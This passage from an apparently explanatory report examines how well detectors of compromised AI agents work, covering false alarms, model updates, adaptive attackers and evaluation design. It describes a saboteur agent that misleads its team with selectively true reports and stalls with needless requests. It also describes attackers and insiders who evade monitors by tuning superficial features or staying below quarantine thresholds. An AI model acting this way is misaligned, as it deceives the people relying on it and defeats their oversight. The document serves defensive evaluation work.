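Jon Baker, of the security company AttackIQ, similarly says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an attacker's agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He recommends checking whether an action makes sense for the agent's role, and checking what happened before and after it.

Detectors may also treat unfamiliar tools as suspicious. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their main detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for another detector, which read the sequence of tool calls, rose from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some tool names during training kept the second detector's rate between 5% and 7%. An operator who gives a specialist new tools should therefore test the detector with those tools before trusting its alerts.

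A detector can also make the opposite error and may never flag a slow saboteur. For example, an agent comparing two suppliers for its team might report every late delivery by the better supplier and none by the worse one. Each message would be true, but together they would mislead the team. Yang and colleagues cite research in which truthful reports steered a group towards a false belief. An agent can similarly delay its team with requests for more analysis that may each be reasonable, and delay is the hardest behaviour for AgentXposed to detect.

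The other agents may then recommend the worse supplier, and a monitor that looks for wrong conclusions could accuse them instead of the saboteur. To find the omission, an investigator would have to compare the saboteur's reports with the delivery records it had read.

A model update can make an honest agent look compromised. Suppose a provider updates the model behind one of five agents, and that agent starts writing long lists instead of short paragraphs. An anomaly detector trained on conversations from before the update might flag the agent, although the agent's aims haven't changed. If the update reaches all five agents, the detector might flag them all.

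*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) retested detectors of injected instructions and found that format alone changed their false-positive rates. In ordinary security software, Sophos had to adjust a rule more than five years old, written to catch disguised commands, because it began flagging commands that AI agents had written in a similar style.

After an update, an operator can run the new version on tasks known to be safe and recalibrate the detector. But tampering can also change how an agent writes, so the operator should confirm that the update took place and caused the change.

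### Attackers who adapt

Measured recall may also be too high, because most tests use attackers that don't adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the eleven evaluations they audited tested adaptive attackers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that all of its reported detection rates would be lower against an attacker who knew the detector.

Some detectors rely on superficial features that an attacker can control. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one such feature, their main detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%, though they did not check whether the altered attacks would still succeed. Kumal and colleagues write that a malicious agent familiar with their system could adjust its behaviour to stay below the quarantine threshold. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a monitor flagged insiders trained against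 their audience in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for an earlier attack.

When attackers adapt to avoid detection, the remaining accusations also become less reliable, because honest agents still cause false alarms. In the example where 1 message in 100 is an attack, a fall in recall from 84% to 20% would reduce precision from 7% to less than 2%. An attacker may also try to frame an innocent agent, which Gosmar and Dahl list among the threats from malicious participants.

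### What a trustworthy evaluation would report

An evaluation meant to support decisions about agents should report the share of honest agents the detector accuses over a stated period or number of messages. Kumal and colleagues come close to this. In their main simulation, the system quarantined all three malicious agents and none of the 19 honest ones. But with so few honest agents, the true false-positive rate could still be about 15%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, an evaluator would need to test about 300 independent honest agents and find no false accusations.

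The evaluation should also give precision at several realistic base rates, since nobody knows how many agents are compromised in a typical working system. PreAct-Bench takes its 8% base rate from the rate of malicious user requests and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends reporting recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which would let operators calculate precision for their own systems.

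Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the evaluator includes. Abbasi and colleagues' main detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised AI agents on company computers, uses a particularly demanding control. It pairs an agent with a "behavioural twin", a harmless program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections but contacts a different remote service. A detector that ignores which service each program contacts must flag both or neither. An evaluator could build a similar control for dissent by pairing an insider that argues for a wrong answer with an honest agent that defends a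 right one just as persistently.

Tests on unseen attacks can expose detectors that have learned the quirks of a dataset. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on synthetic sessions and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, where their AUCs fell to between 47% and 52%, no better than guessing. One of them, which read the full text of each session, had scored almost perfectly on the synthetic data. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones, so it helped the detector separate the two even though it has nothing to do with how a hijacked agent behaves.

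AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark, did much better on the recorded runs, with an AUC of 93%. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 10% of the alerts from its standard decision rule would be correct with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

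Evaluators should also test agents that run on unfamiliar models. The recorded runs came from five models, but a single version of GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the successful hijacks, so the runs are weak evidence about how a detector would handle attacks on a new model.

Time to detection matters because a late alert may do little to limit the damage. In Kumal and colleagues' simulation, the agent that corrupted all its work lasted two rounds before quarantine, the one that corrupted 70% lasted 11, and the one that corrupted 60% lasted 20. During the attack phase, the system's task success rate fell from 100% to 87.6%. An evaluation should report how much harm each attacker did before detection and how many attackers the detector never caught.

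Finally, an evaluation should measure the harm done by wrongly removing an honest agent. If 7% of accusations are right, removing every accused agent makes sense only if leaving an attacker in place does at least 13 times as much harm as removing an honest agent. Evaluators could measure the harm from removal by running the same tasks with and without an agent they know to be honest, and they should repeat this for each role in the team.

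The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the operator responds. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false alarm may take a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but an automatic notice interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. The operator could use that time to check an AI agent's logs and suspend its riskiest permissions while it continues its other work.
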